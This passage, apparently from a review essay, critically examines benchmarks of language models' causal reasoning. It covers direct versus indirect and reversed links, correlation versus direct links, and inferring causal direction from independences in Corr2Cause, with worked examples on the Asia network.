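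Their own test, in which models could answer yes or no for each direction, is more telling. They used five wordings, of which three are only about a connection (such as "Are X and Y causally related?") and two are about a direction. The averages they publish for GPT-4 on altitude and temperature fit only one pattern, in which it linked the two variables in both directions under three wordings, found no link under another, and gave the right answer, a single arrow from altitude to temperature, under the remaining one. Answering yes both ways is reasonable if the question is only about a connection. Even so, a pair that is trivial when the model has to pick a direction is much less trivial when the model must also decide whether there is a link.

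The usual reply to the objection is that correct causal knowledge is useful however a model acquired it. Most doctors learned from a textbook that smoking causes lung cancer, and that does not make their advice worse. Zečević and colleagues accept part of this reply, since under their definition the source of a causal fact does not matter as long as the model knows it. Tu and colleagues likewise warn against treating ChatGPT's answers as discoveries, but add that some of its correct answers would be hard to get even from an expert and could help data-driven methods with difficult cases.

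Kasetty and colleagues found some evidence that models can also disregard a familiar fact when it no longer applies. They described a graph in which A causes B, added that someone had set B to a fixed value from outside, and asked whether A would still affect B. It would not, because the intervention removes the arrow from A to B. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, whether the variables were named with random letters or after a real Tübingen pair. GPT-4 Turbo was right in 14 of 15 trials with letters and 12 of 15 with Tübingen names, too small a difference to show that familiar facts interfered with its reasoning. However, the prompt contained the graph, so the experiment tested reasoning about a known cause rather than causal discovery.

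The reply works well for someone who wants an established fact, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody has answered in print. It also leaves open whether a model is recalling a benchmark's own answers, which Srivastava and colleagues test by checking whether models can reproduce published graphs. Finally, it works only if the knowledge fits the question, and someone building a graph needs to know more than that smoking leads to breathlessness.

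### Direct, indirect and reversed links

The largest test of the third question, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, August 2026), covered 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. All 12 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the results provide little evidence about the leading closed models.

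They used six graphs from CausalGraphBench, with between 7 and 186 variables. The graphs cover chest disease, river ecology, the risks and benefits of a COVID vaccine, coal gasifier failures, liver disease and, in Munin1, electrical tests of muscles. The smallest, AsiaM, is a version of Asia with seven variables and eight edges. It omits the "either disease" variable and links tuberculosis and lung cancer directly to their symptoms. Smoking is still only an indirect cause of breathlessness.

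Each model answered a yes/no question about every ordered pair, 41,354 in all, under five styles of prompt:

- names only, with a short description of the subject
- the same with a definition of each variable
- definitions plus an instruction to think step by step
- definitions plus five worked examples, such as "smoking causes lung cancer" (yes) and "exercise causes income" (no)
- definitions, worked examples and step-by-step thinking together

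This comes to about 2.5 million answers. Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs without an edge from A to B into three groups and counted how often the models wrongly answered yes:

| Relation in the reference graph | Questions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B indirectly | 161,520 | 40.0% |
| B directly causes A | 29,559 | 36.0% |
| Anything else without an edge from A to B | 2,256,303 | 28.2% |

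For comparison, the models answered yes to about 51% of the true edges, averaging the published recall figures over all 494 edges. They were therefore only 11 percentage points more likely to accept a direct cause than an indirect one. Across the six networks, recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and network. Mean F1 for the larger models ranged from 0.68 on AsiaM to 0.03 on Munin1.

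Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that models can often tell that two variables are causally related but not whether the link is direct or which way it runs. Indirect pairs had a higher false-positive rate than the "anything else" group in all six networks, and reversed pairs did in five. But the overall rates mostly reflect Munin1, which supplies over 80% of the questions. The "anything else" group is also mixed, since it includes pairs in which B causes A indirectly. Because this group is so large, it accounts for nearly 90% of all the false edges. A graph built from these answers would therefore contain more false links between variables with no causal path from A to B than shortcuts along real causal paths.

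### Was the question clear?

Some of the errors on indirect causes may come from the prompts. Kumar and colleagues describe every prompt as asking whether A *directly* causes B, but the templates in their appendix all read "does A cause B?" In three of the five, "directly" appears only in the next instruction, where the model has to give its confidence that A directly causes B. The step-by-step prompt without examples doesn't contain the word at all. A model that answers yes for smoking and breathlessness has answered the question as worded correctly, but Kumar and colleagues count that answer as a false positive.

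The templates also have no place for a list of the other variables. They contain a description of the subject, the names of the two variables and, except in the names-only prompt, their definitions. Without the list, even an expert could not be sure whether a link was direct, because they would not know whether bronchitis was in the graph. The worked examples don't show that the answer should be no for an indirect cause, because both of the "no" examples involve variables with no obvious causal link.

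These problems do not justify accepting reversed links. For example, lung cancer does not cause smoking under any reading of "cause". The false-positive rate of 36.0% on such pairs is the clearest evidence in the study that the models' judgement is poor, although the reference graphs also depend partly on expert choice.

### Confident mistakes

The models also had to state their confidence as a percentage. Their confidence was at least 80% in 80.8% of the cases where they wrongly accepted an indirect link, 84.6% of those where they wrongly accepted a reversed link, and 78.4% of the other false positives. In each group, fewer than 1% of the false positives had a confidence below 50%.

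The style of prompt made a large difference. The table below shows how often a model answered yes to a pair without an edge and gave a confidence of 80% or more:

| Prompt | Indirect | Reversed | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 13.6% | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| With definitions | 21.7% | 21.8% | 12.1% |
| Step-by-step thinking | 35.2% | 30.3% | 21.5% |
| Worked examples | 35.8% | 36.6% | 25.0% |
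| Worked examples and step-by-step thinking | 55.2% | 46.4% | 42.5% |

The models made more confident mistakes when they were given more guidance. This may be because a model that has to explain its answer can usually find some way for A to lead to B, and an explanation with intermediate steps looks like an indirect cause. The worked examples may also have encouraged the models to say yes, since that was the answer in three of the five.

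In general, stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A useful confidence score should usually be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. It was higher about 45% of the time for the larger models and about 36% for the smaller ones, both worse than chance. Ambiguous prompts may explain part of this. Three of the prompts ask for a yes or no followed by the confidence that A directly causes B. One of them includes worked examples that clarify the meaning, but with the other two, a model that is sure there is no link could sensibly answer "No, 5%". Kumar and colleagues would score this as a correct answer with very low confidence. The ambiguity doesn't affect the false positives, because confidence in a yes answer is the same as confidence that A directly causes B.

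Agreement between prompts was more informative than stated confidence. Among the larger models, an answer that stayed the same across the five prompts was more likely to be right, and the same comparison of right and wrong answers gave 77%. Raising the required agreement to four prompts out of five removed 44.7% of the predicted edges and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, while F1 barely changed. With only six networks, the advantage of agreement over stated confidence was not statistically significant after Kumar and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

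### Offering three answers

Asking about each direction separately allows a model to answer yes both times, which no causal graph permits. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the model had to choose between "A directly causes B", "B directly causes A" and "no direct edge". This also removes the ambiguity about indirect causes, though the prompt still doesn't list the other variables. Four models took the test on four of the networks, with definitions in the prompt:

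| Model | F1 with yes/no questions | F1 with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Three of the four models improved, but not always in a useful way. With yes/no questions, Llama-3.3-70B proposed very few edges and found just one of the 273 in Munin1. With three possible answers, it found 196 but also drew arrows between 91% of the pairs that have no edge. Its structural Hamming distance, adjusted for network size and averaged over the four networks, more than quadrupled. Phi-4 drew arrows between only 13% of Munin1's unlinked pairs.

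Llama's answers on Munin1 seem to reflect a bias towards the first option more than causal judgement. It found 99% of the edges that ran from the variable listed first to the one listed second, but neither it nor Qwen3-4B found any that ran the other way. Cai and colleagues had avoided this bias by shuffling. Kumar and colleagues kept the order fixed, and every edge in the river network happened to run from the first variable to the second, so a model that always chose the first option would have got every direction right.

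The separate yes/no questions and the missing word "directly" therefore cannot fully explain the errors, because many false edges remain in the three-way test, which corrects both.

### Finding causes in a text

Researchers also use "pairwise causal discovery" to mean finding causal links stated in text. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, January 2026) tested 13 open models on passages from 12 datasets covering medicine, finance, news and everyday situations. In the first task, detection, the model decides whether a passage states a causal link. In the second, extraction, it picks out the phrases that name the cause and the effect.

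The rules for what counts as a stated cause are strict. "Smoking damages the lungs" qualifies, but "Scientists believe X causes Y" does not, because it only reports a claim. Eight annotators labelled the passages, chose "non-causal" whenever they were unsure, and kept only passages they all agreed on. The annotators recognised 95% of the causal passages.

No model came close to that. The best average for detection was 49.57%, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the best for extraction was 47.12%, from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In the detection table, 12 of the 13 models scored higher on single sentences without a word such as "caused", although Anuyah and colleagues write that models did best on explicit statements within one sentence. The explicit sentences were probably harder because they included decoys like "The cause of the rash is unknown", which contain a causal word but state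 no cause.

These scores partly measure whether a model can produce an answer in the required form. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 1.18% on detection, far below what guessing should achieve, while the version trained further to follow instructions averaged 35.39%. The DeepSeek models often ran out of space before they finished reasoning and gave no answer. For the best extraction model, missing answers made up 35.7% of the total, while answers that swapped cause and effect made up only 4.1%.

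Reading a stated cause and judging an edge are different skills. When reading a stated cause, the model has the evidence in the passage and should ignore what it knows about the world. If a passage stated as fact that lung cancer makes people smoke, the model should extract that claim. When judging an edge, the model has no passage to rely on and has to consider what else is in the graph. For example, given the sentence "Smoking left him short of breath", a model would be correct to extract smoking as the cause and breathlessness as the effect, but an edge from smoking to breathlessness would be false in the Asia network.

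### From pairs to a network

The second premise in the case for varied tests was that success on pairs does not imply success on a network. Suppose a model correctly answered "does A cause B, by any route?" for all 56 ordered pairs in Asia. If someone treated each of its 18 yes answers as an edge, the graph would contain the eight true edges and ten false ones that represent indirect causes. Its precision would be 0.44 and its F1 would be 0.62.

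A short program could repair this graph by deleting every arrow that duplicates a longer chain of arrows. This would remove smoking → breathlessness and the other nine, and leave exactly the eight true edges. The method fails in networks where one variable affects another both directly and through a third, because it would delete the direct edge too. It also needs almost all the answers to be correct. With models that accept more than a third of reversed links, many of the chains would be wrong.

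The premise therefore holds in practice, even if perfect pairwise knowledge would sometimes be enough to recover the network. A model can score high on the Tübingen pairs without being able to tell direct causes from indirect ones, since the test never requires it to reject a link. The evidence that a high score and this inability occur in the same model is indirect, because GPT-4 scored the 96% and the false-positive rates come from 12 other models. A fairer test would give the same model both tasks and include the full list of variables in every question about a direct link.

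## Asking which variables are correlated and which are directly linked

The best reason to include correlation in a test of causal ability is that a model can confuse it with a causal relation. If a model is asked which pairs of variables in the Asia network are directly linked, it may instead answer which pairs are correlated. It will still be right about the directly linked pairs, because they are also correlated, and about the independent pairs, because they are neither linked nor correlated. The mistake will show only in its answers about pairs that are correlated but not directly linked.

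### The 28 pairs in the Asia network

Of Asia's 28 pairs, eight are directly linked, 14 are d-connected without a direct link, and six are independent. Here are two of each kind, with percentages calculated from the 1988 probabilities:

| Pair | Relation | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and bronchitis | Directly linked | 60% of smokers have bronchitis, 30% of others |
| Visit to Asia and tuberculosis | Directly linked | 5% of visitors have tuberculosis, 1% of others |
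| X-ray and breathlessness | Correlated, no direct link | 64% of patients with an abnormal X-ray are breathless, 41% of others |
| Visit to Asia and X-ray | Correlated, no direct link | 14.5% of visitors have an abnormal X-ray, 11.0% of others |
| Visit to Asia and smoking | Independent | 50% of visitors smoke, and 50% of others |
| Tuberculosis and bronchitis | Independent | 45% of tuberculosis patients have bronchitis, and 45% of others |

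A model that treated every correlated pair as directly linked would report 22 direct links, of which eight exist. Its recall would be 1.0, its precision 0.36 and its F1 0.53. If the test left out the 14 pairs that are correlated but not directly linked, the same model would get a perfect score.

The strength of a correlation does not show whether a link is direct. The correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent variables and 1 for a perfect match, is 0.15 for X-ray and breathlessness but only 0.04 for a visit to Asia and tuberculosis, although only the second pair is directly linked. A visit to Asia and the X-ray count as correlated under the d-connection rule, but their coefficient is only 0.01. A researcher would need records of about 60,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak at the usual 5% significance level.

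### How CausalBN-Bench marks correlation

Zhou and colleagues treat "direct correlation" (the two variables share an edge) and "indirect correlation" (they are d-connected but share no edge) separately. When a question asks about one kind, the correct answer is yes for pairs of that kind and no for all other pairs.

Zhou and colleagues use the same five wordings to ask about direct and indirect correlation, including "Are Var. A and Var. B correlated?" and "Do Var. A and Var. B have a connection?" None contains the word "direct" or "indirect", so "yes" for smoking and bronchitis is correct when the answer key is for direct correlation and wrong when it is for indirect correlation. The reverse is true for X-ray and breathlessness.

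No model could score well on both direct and indirect correlation. In the Asia network, a model that answered yes for exactly the correlated pairs would have an F1 of 0.53 for direct correlation and 0.78 for indirect. A model that answered yes for every pair would get 0.44 and 0.67.

The published averages are lower still. The table gives them for six networks, along with the averages for the skeleton task:

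| Network | Variables | Direct correlation, F1 | Indirect correlation, F1 | Skeleton, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Alarm | 37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Hepar II | 70 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Win95PTS | 76 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Some models produced invalid output, which lowers the correlation averages. Part of the drop on larger networks is expected because direct links are rarer there.

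### Correlation without any numbers

In this task, Zhou and colleagues derive the correct answers from the reference graph, and the models answer from the variable names. Neither calculates a correlation, so the task tests whether a model knows, or can guess, that two variables are correlated.

This makes the independent pairs a problem. To explain why they rewrote "Asia" as "Visiting to Asia", Zhou and colleagues reason that travel to Asia could lead to respiratory disease and then to lung cancer, which suggests that the visit and lung cancer are correlated. This reasonable guess is wrong according to their own answer key, because the two variables are independent in the reference graph. Smoking and tuberculosis are also independent in the graph, although smokers are more likely to get tuberculosis in reality. A model with good medical knowledge would lose marks on these pairs because Lauritzen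 and Spiegelhalter simplified their fictional clinic.

Population surveys would make a better answer key. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses large surveys to test whether models know how variables are associated in the real world. It distinguishes this knowledge of observed frequencies from knowledge of what an intervention would do. A benchmark based on such surveys can't be wrong about how smoking and tuberculosis are associated just because a teaching example omits an arrow.

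### The skeleton questions

The skeleton task begins with the question "Are Var. A and Var. B directly related?" The correct answers are the same as in the direct correlation task, so any difference between a model's scores on the two must come from the wording.

Two further questions bring in a third variable. In one, the premise is that if A and B are not directly related, they are conditionally related under C. In the other, the premise is that they are *not* conditionally related under C. The question in both is whether A and B are related under this condition. Each premise seems to contain the answer, yes in the first case and no in the second. A model could answer correctly by repeating the premise, with no information about what A, B and C were.

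Zhou and colleagues report that most models had an accuracy of around 60% on the skeleton task. A model that always answered no to the first question would be correct for 71% of the pairs in Asia and 96% of those in Win95PTS. GPT-4 Turbo scored 57% and 64% on these networks. The comparison is rough because the scores also include the conditional questions, and Zhou and colleagues do not say how many there were.

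The scores are hard to interpret. On Water, a network with 66 edges among its 496 pairs of variables, LLaMA-7B has an accuracy of 99.9% but an F1 of 0.67. If the only questions had been whether each pair was directly linked, that accuracy would mean at most one wrong answer and an F1 close to 1. Either "yes" was the correct answer to very few questions, or Zhou and colleagues averaged F1 in a way they do not describe.

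### Why the ranking changed

The best models on one task were not the best on the other. GPT-4 Turbo led on correlation for almost every network but was only average on the skeleton task. InternLM-20B did the reverse. Averaged over the 14 networks, the skeleton accuracies include some surprising results:

| Model | Mean skeleton accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 86% |
| InternLM-20B | 82% |
| LLaMA-33B | 74% |
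| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% |
| InternLM-7B | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the skeleton task tests causal inference, while the correlation and causality tasks depend more on prior knowledge. But the tasks don't separate these two abilities. The first skeleton question requires the same prior knowledge as direct correlation, and the other two supply the conditional relation, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

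A simpler explanation is that the models differed in how readily they said yes and how they handled an awkward prompt. InternLM-7B scored 12%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions, so it must have given unusable answers or been systematically wrong. It is also hard to believe that LLaMA-7B was better at causal inference than both GPT-4 Turbo and a model from its own family with nearly five times as many parameters.

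Results with worked examples fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues added three solved questions from other networks, the average skeleton F1 on Win95PTS rose from 0.31 to 0.40, while the F1 for correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.18. The examples contained no facts about printers, so the gain presumably came from showing the models what kind of answer to give.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their five wordings of the correlation question. The average F1 for all models stayed between 0.28 and 0.31, which suggests that small changes of phrasing matter little. However, the figures for the GPT models are doubtful. Their five accuracies match, to four decimal places, those that Zhou and colleagues report for a different task, on causal structures such as chains and common causes. The corresponding F1 scores are all lower by 0.027. At least one of the two tables probably contains an error.

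### Is correlation the easier task?

Zhou and colleagues designed the tasks to get harder from correlation to skeleton to causality. On small networks, the average F1 is higher for correlation than for skeleton, consistent with that order. But on all three large networks, the skeleton F1 is about twice the correlation F1.

Part of this gap exists because the skeleton average leaves out six models that could not handle the prompts, while the correlation average covers all 19. But even if those six scored zero on correlation, the other 13 would average only about 0.23 on Win95PTS, compared with 0.31 for the skeleton.

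These figures are hard to reconcile with one of the benchmark's main findings, that performance on large networks does not differ significantly between the three tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that models rely on associations between names and do not distinguish between the tasks. It could equally mean that all the scores were too low, and three large networks too few, to reveal a real difference.

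Comparing a model's answers pair by pair across tasks can show whether it is only judging if the two names go together, particularly for pairs like X-ray and breathlessness, where the correct answer changes with the question. Similar scores would not settle this. A model that answered this way would give the same answers on every task, but its scores would differ because the answer keys differ.

Zhou and colleagues also say that indirect correlation is considerably harder to recognise than direct correlation, because it requires a model to follow several steps. But the difference in average F1 over the 14 networks is small, with 0.295 for direct correlation and 0.285 for indirect. A model also doesn't always need to follow the steps. Most people know that smoking and breathlessness go together without thinking about bronchitis. Seeing that the link is indirect takes more knowledge. So for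 familiar pairs, it is probably easier to tell whether two variables are correlated than whether they are directly linked. But to recognise that a visit to Asia is correlated with an abnormal X-ray, a model would have to work through tuberculosis.

### Calculating a correlation from a table

Several benchmarks test how well language models measure correlations. The models can use what they know about the variables as well as the numbers. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) separates the two by asking models to predict numerical values, once with the real variable names and once with anonymous ones. It scores the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average value, and negative for worse ones. With no examples to learn from, the median R² was −13.4 without names and −0.335 with them, so the names helped a lot, but the predictions were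 still worse than the average value. Without names, the models improved steadily as the number of examples rose from 5 to 100, so they were also learning from the numbers. But from 25 examples onwards they did worse than TabPFN, a machine-learning model for tables.

QRData tests whether models can answer questions by analysing data. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?*, collected 411 questions and 195 data sheets, with an average of about 15,000 rows each. Of these questions, 142 are statistical, such as finding a confidence interval, and 269 are causal. The table shows the percentage answered correctly:

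| | Statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15% | 27% |
| GPT-4 reasoning in words | 25% | 43% |
| GPT-4 running code | 79% | 47% |
| Graduate students, on a sample of 50 questions | 89% | 69% |

Letting GPT-4 run code more than tripled its score on statistical questions but barely changed its score on causal ones. The comparison is informative because both scores come from the same model and the same collection of data sheets. GPT-4 could usually calculate what it needed but often drew the wrong causal conclusion.

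On multiple-choice causal questions, providing the data seemed to lower the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. GPT-4 scored 60.0% without the data and 50.7% with it, and Gemini-Pro scored 48.8% without it and 45.4% with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with the data, from 25.3% to 35.1%. Random guessing would score 35.7%.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two damaged nerve roots, one on each side of the spine. GPT-4 had to choose whether the first damage causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. Without the data, it correctly chose neither, citing the fact that the nerves were on different sides and at different levels. With the data, it calculated how often patients with each condition also had the other. The two percentages differed, and GPT-4 treated the difference as evidence of a causal direction.

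That method cannot work. For any two conditions A and B,

P(B | A) / P(A | B) = P(B) / P(A)

so the comparison shows only which condition is more common. In the Asia clinic, 57% of lung cancer patients have bronchitis, but only 7% of bronchitis patients have lung cancer. By GPT-4's reasoning, lung cancer would cause bronchitis. In fact, bronchitis is simply more common, and the two are correlated because smoking causes both.

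### Newer tests with data

These results are from 2023 models, and scores on QRData rose only slowly at first. GPT-4 scored 58% overall, and *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) reports 61% for DeepSeek-V3.1 on a single attempt and 62% for DataMind-14B, a much smaller model trained for data analysis. The paper does not report separate scores for the statistical and causal questions.

By October 2026, several models could answer clearly specified questions about data almost perfectly. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated systems of 10 to 30 variables, where they could request samples and analyse them with code. One set of 50 questions asks about the probability of one variable, its probability given another, or the effect of changing a variable. When planning, analysis and interpretation were split into separate stages, Claude Sonnet 5.5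 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered all 50 correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% correctly.

GPT-6 Astra scored only 62%, but probably more because of the set-up than its ability with statistics. On the benchmark's main causal questions, it scored 41% with the same staged set-up and 77% with a single prompt. It also did best on a harder task, repairing a failing system by experiment, which Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues designed so that a repair chosen from correlations alone would usually fail. They accepted its solution in only 43% of cases.

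Other recent benchmarks separate skills that QRData combines. In *SleuthBench* (2026), a model must find a statistical pattern that researchers planted in a public dataset, so the correct answer does not depend on anyone's causal graph. *CausalDS* (2026) explicitly separates reading data from judging causes based on a description. It supplies a table for many of its tasks but only a story for those that involve recovering a graph.

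Two more benchmarks test models on misleading evidence. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) uses medical scenarios in which the numbers show no link. In one table, outcomes split 40 to 60 whether or not the supposed cause is present, and the model has to judge how effective that cause is. This is a cleaner test of independence than asking about tuberculosis and smoking, because the evidence is in the prompt. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* covers selection bias and Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation reverses when the data are split into groups. In both cases, a model can calculate every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

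### Can the two tasks show which ability is missing?

The third premise in the case for varied tests was that tasks of graded difficulty show which ability a model lacks. QRData supports this premise, because GPT-4's high statistical score and low causal score point to a specific weakness. CausalBN-Bench's correlation and skeleton tasks do not, because they test too much of the same knowledge and their scores depend too heavily on the wording and the answer key.

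The idea would work with a few changes. The correct answer to "are these correlated?" should be yes for all 22 d-connected pairs in Asia, and the question about direct links should list the other variables. The most useful result would be how a model answers both questions for the 14 pairs that are d-connected but not directly linked, such as X-ray and breathlessness. If it answers yes to both, it is confusing correlation with a direct link, and if it answers no to both, it has missed the correlation.

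## Asking for the direction of cause from correlations

Knowing that smoking and bronchitis are directly linked does not show which one causes the other. Measurements can determine the direction of some links in a network, but for others no amount of data is enough, and the correct answer to a question about direction is that it cannot be determined from the data. Corr2Cause, a benchmark that removes the variable names and tests what can be inferred from correlations alone, is built around this distinction.

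### Six graphs that fit the same data

Suppose an analyst knows every independence in the Asia network but not what the variables mean. (The names below only make the steps easier to follow. The independences come from the d-separation rule, which avoids the trouble that "either disease" causes in real data.) The analyst can work out directions in the same way as PC:

1. Twenty of the 28 pairs are independent, either outright or when some other variables are held fixed. These pairs have no link, which leaves the eight links of the skeleton.
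2. In 11 places, two unlinked variables share a neighbour. The neighbour is a collider if the analyst did not need to hold it fixed to make the other two independent, which is true in two places. Tuberculosis and lung cancer are independent with nothing held fixed, so both point into "either disease". "Either disease" and bronchitis are independent given smoking alone, so both point into breathlessness. That gives four directions.
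3. The link between "either disease" and the X-ray must point to the X-ray, since the reverse would create colliders that step 2 ruled out. That gives a fifth direction.
4. Three links remain. The one between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis can point either way. The two that join smoking to lung cancer and bronchitis allow four combinations, but if both arrows pointed into smoking, it would be a collider, and step 2 ruled that out too.

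Three possibilities are left for smoking. It may cause both lung cancer and bronchitis, or either disease may cause smoking, which then causes the other. The visit's link can point in two directions, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible graphs, none of which contains a loop. These graphs form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class when they have the same skeleton and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no link between them.

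A larger sample would not help, because both directions of the arrow can produce the same data. In the 1988 probabilities, 1% of patients have visited Asia, and tuberculosis affects 5% of them and 1% of the others. The arrow can be reversed, so that tuberculosis "causes" the visit, if 1.04% of patients have tuberculosis, and 4.8% of those patients and 0.96% of the others have been to Asia. In both versions, 0.05% of patients have visited Asia and have tuberculosis, and the other three combinations of visit and tuberculosis also have matching percentages.

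The variable names make the direction of all three links clear. Tuberculosis cannot cause a trip that came before it, and hardly anyone takes up smoking because of lung cancer or bronchitis. Each link needs its own fact, because someone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer still can't infer whether bronchitis causes smoking. An experiment could also establish the directions. An analyst with good data would need to ask a language model about only these three of the 28 pairs. However, the analyst could not use the data to catch a mistake on these pairs, and the models that Kumar and colleagues tested accepted 36% of reversed links.

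A test of causal direction must therefore make clear what information the model is allowed to use. Someone who can read the variable names can answer yes to "Does smoking directly cause bronchitis?", but that answer does not follow from the statistical independences alone.

### Chains, common causes and colliders

CausalBN-Bench asks about direction with the names visible. One set of questions covers the three basic structures: whether one variable causes another through a chain, whether two variables share a common cause, and whether they share a common effect (a collider). Zhou and colleagues report these average F1 scores:

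| Structure | Closed models (GPT) | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Common cause | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Collider | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Their abstract says that language models "struggle with collider structures but excel at chain structures". The section that presents the scores calls the differences between the three structures not significant, but also says that models are better at chains and worse at colliders. The scores better support the statement that the differences are not significant. The closed models' F1 of 0.49 on chains is too low to count as excelling, and the open models did equally badly on common causes and colliders. The closed models' chain score also averages two questions, one for each direction, on which they scored 0.52 and 0.46. That gap is slightly larger than the one between chains and common causes.

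The structures also differ in how often the right answer is yes. In Asia, the first variable is an indirect cause of the second in 10 of the 56 ordered pairs, while two of the 28 unordered pairs share a direct common cause and two share a direct common effect. A model that always answered yes, with no ability to identify any of these structures, would have an F1 of 0.30 on chains and 0.13 on each of the others. This gap is larger than any difference between structures in the table.

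Even a real weakness on colliders would mean something different here than it would for PC. Colliders are useful to PC because they produce a pattern of independences that reveals direction. A model given only names cannot use that pattern. It has to infer whether two things have a common effect, and nearly any two illnesses do, since both may make a patient tired or lead them to see a doctor. Whether the answer counts as right depends on which of those effects the network includes.

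### A chain with every link supplied

Zhou and colleagues call their letter chains "CoT-analogous", after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In a typical prompt, they tell the model that A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, then ask whether A causes D. Nearly all the models with more than 6 billion parameters could do this.

The task tests transitivity, the rule that lets someone chain statements of the same kind together. The same reasoning works for "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, C is taller than D", which involves no causes. The prompt supplies every link and its direction, so the model doesn't have to work out either.

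Discovery would start from what the chain leaves behind in the data. All four variables would be correlated, A would be independent of C and D given B, and D would be independent of A and B given C. Four graphs fit those facts, one starting from each variable:

- A → B → C → D
- A ← B → C → D
- A ← B ← C → D
- A ← B ← C ← D

A causes D only in the first graph, so a model asked whether the correlations show that A causes D should answer no. If the prompt stated the first graph's arrows instead of only their statistical consequences, the correct answer for the same four variables would be yes.

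### How Corr2Cause works

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests whether models can infer causal relations from correlations. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis. The premise describes a "closed system" of two to six variables and lists their correlations and independences. The hypothesis states a causal relation between two of the variables, and the model decides whether it follows from the premise. The variables are named only by letters, so knowledge of a subject such as medicine doesn't help.

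A computer program generated the items. It listed all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six nodes and used d-separation to group them into 2,376 equivalence classes. For each pair of variables it then wrote six hypotheses: that the first directly causes the second, that the second directly causes the first, that the first indirectly causes the second, that the second indirectly causes the first, that they have a common cause, and that they have a common effect. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the class.

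The classes contain 2.66 graphs on average, but this understates the ambiguity because the program treats graphs that differ only in their labels as one. With two variables, for instance, it counts A → B and B → A as a single graph, even though the task is to choose between them.

Small changes to the premise can reverse the answer. If A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other, C must be a collider, and "A directly causes C" is valid. If A and B are instead correlated but become independent given C, then C may be a common cause or the middle of a chain in either direction. A directly causes C in only one of those three graphs, so the hypothesis is invalid.

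### One item worked by hand

A harder item, number 590 in the test set, appears in a paper by Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. It has five variables, A to E, and the hypothesis is that A and C have at least one common effect. These independences are enough to solve it:

- A and B are independent.
- B and D are independent given A and C.
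- C and E are independent given A and B.
- D and E are independent given A and C.

Five variables make ten pairs. Removing these four leaves six links: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.

The next step is to find the colliders. A and B have no link but share two neighbours, C and E, and they are independent with nothing held fixed. Both neighbours are therefore colliders, so A → C ← B and A → E ← B. The other three unlinked pairs add no colliders, because each of their shared neighbours is among the variables held fixed.

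Two links, C–D and A–D, still lack a direction. B points into C, and B and D have no link, so an arrow from D to C would create a collider that the premise rules out. The arrow must run from C to D. Since A causes C and C causes D, an arrow from D to A would close a loop, so the A–D arrow must run from A to D.

Every link now has a direction, so the class contains just one graph. In that graph both A and C point to D, which makes D their common effect, and the hypothesis is valid.

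Sun and colleagues gave this item, along with instructions for the PC algorithm, to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model produced 47,000 characters of reasoning, misapplied the rule for blocked paths, dropped the link between A and D, and answered no. Solving the item by hand takes only a few paragraphs, but wrongly deleting one link is enough to make the solution wrong.

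### Near-chance results and fragile training

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models. The best was BART MNLI, which was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with an F1 of 0.33. GPT-4 had 0.29. They compare these scores with random guessing, which they put at 0.20. About 15% of the test hypotheses are valid, so a model that accepted every hypothesis would score 0.26, which is a tougher baseline. Always answering no would be right about 85% of the time but have an F1 of zero.

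GPT-4's answers depended heavily on the type of hypothesis. It accepted none of the valid claims of direct causation. It accepted all the valid claims about common causes, but also so many invalid ones that only 12% of its yes answers were right. Its best F1 score, 0.44, was on common effects, but the published figures imply that about 32% of those hypotheses are valid, so always answering yes would have scored 0.49. GPT-4's score therefore need not contradict CausalBN-Bench, where the GPT models did worst on colliders (common effects). Scores on either benchmark are good evidence of which structures a model understands only if they take into account how common each right answer is.

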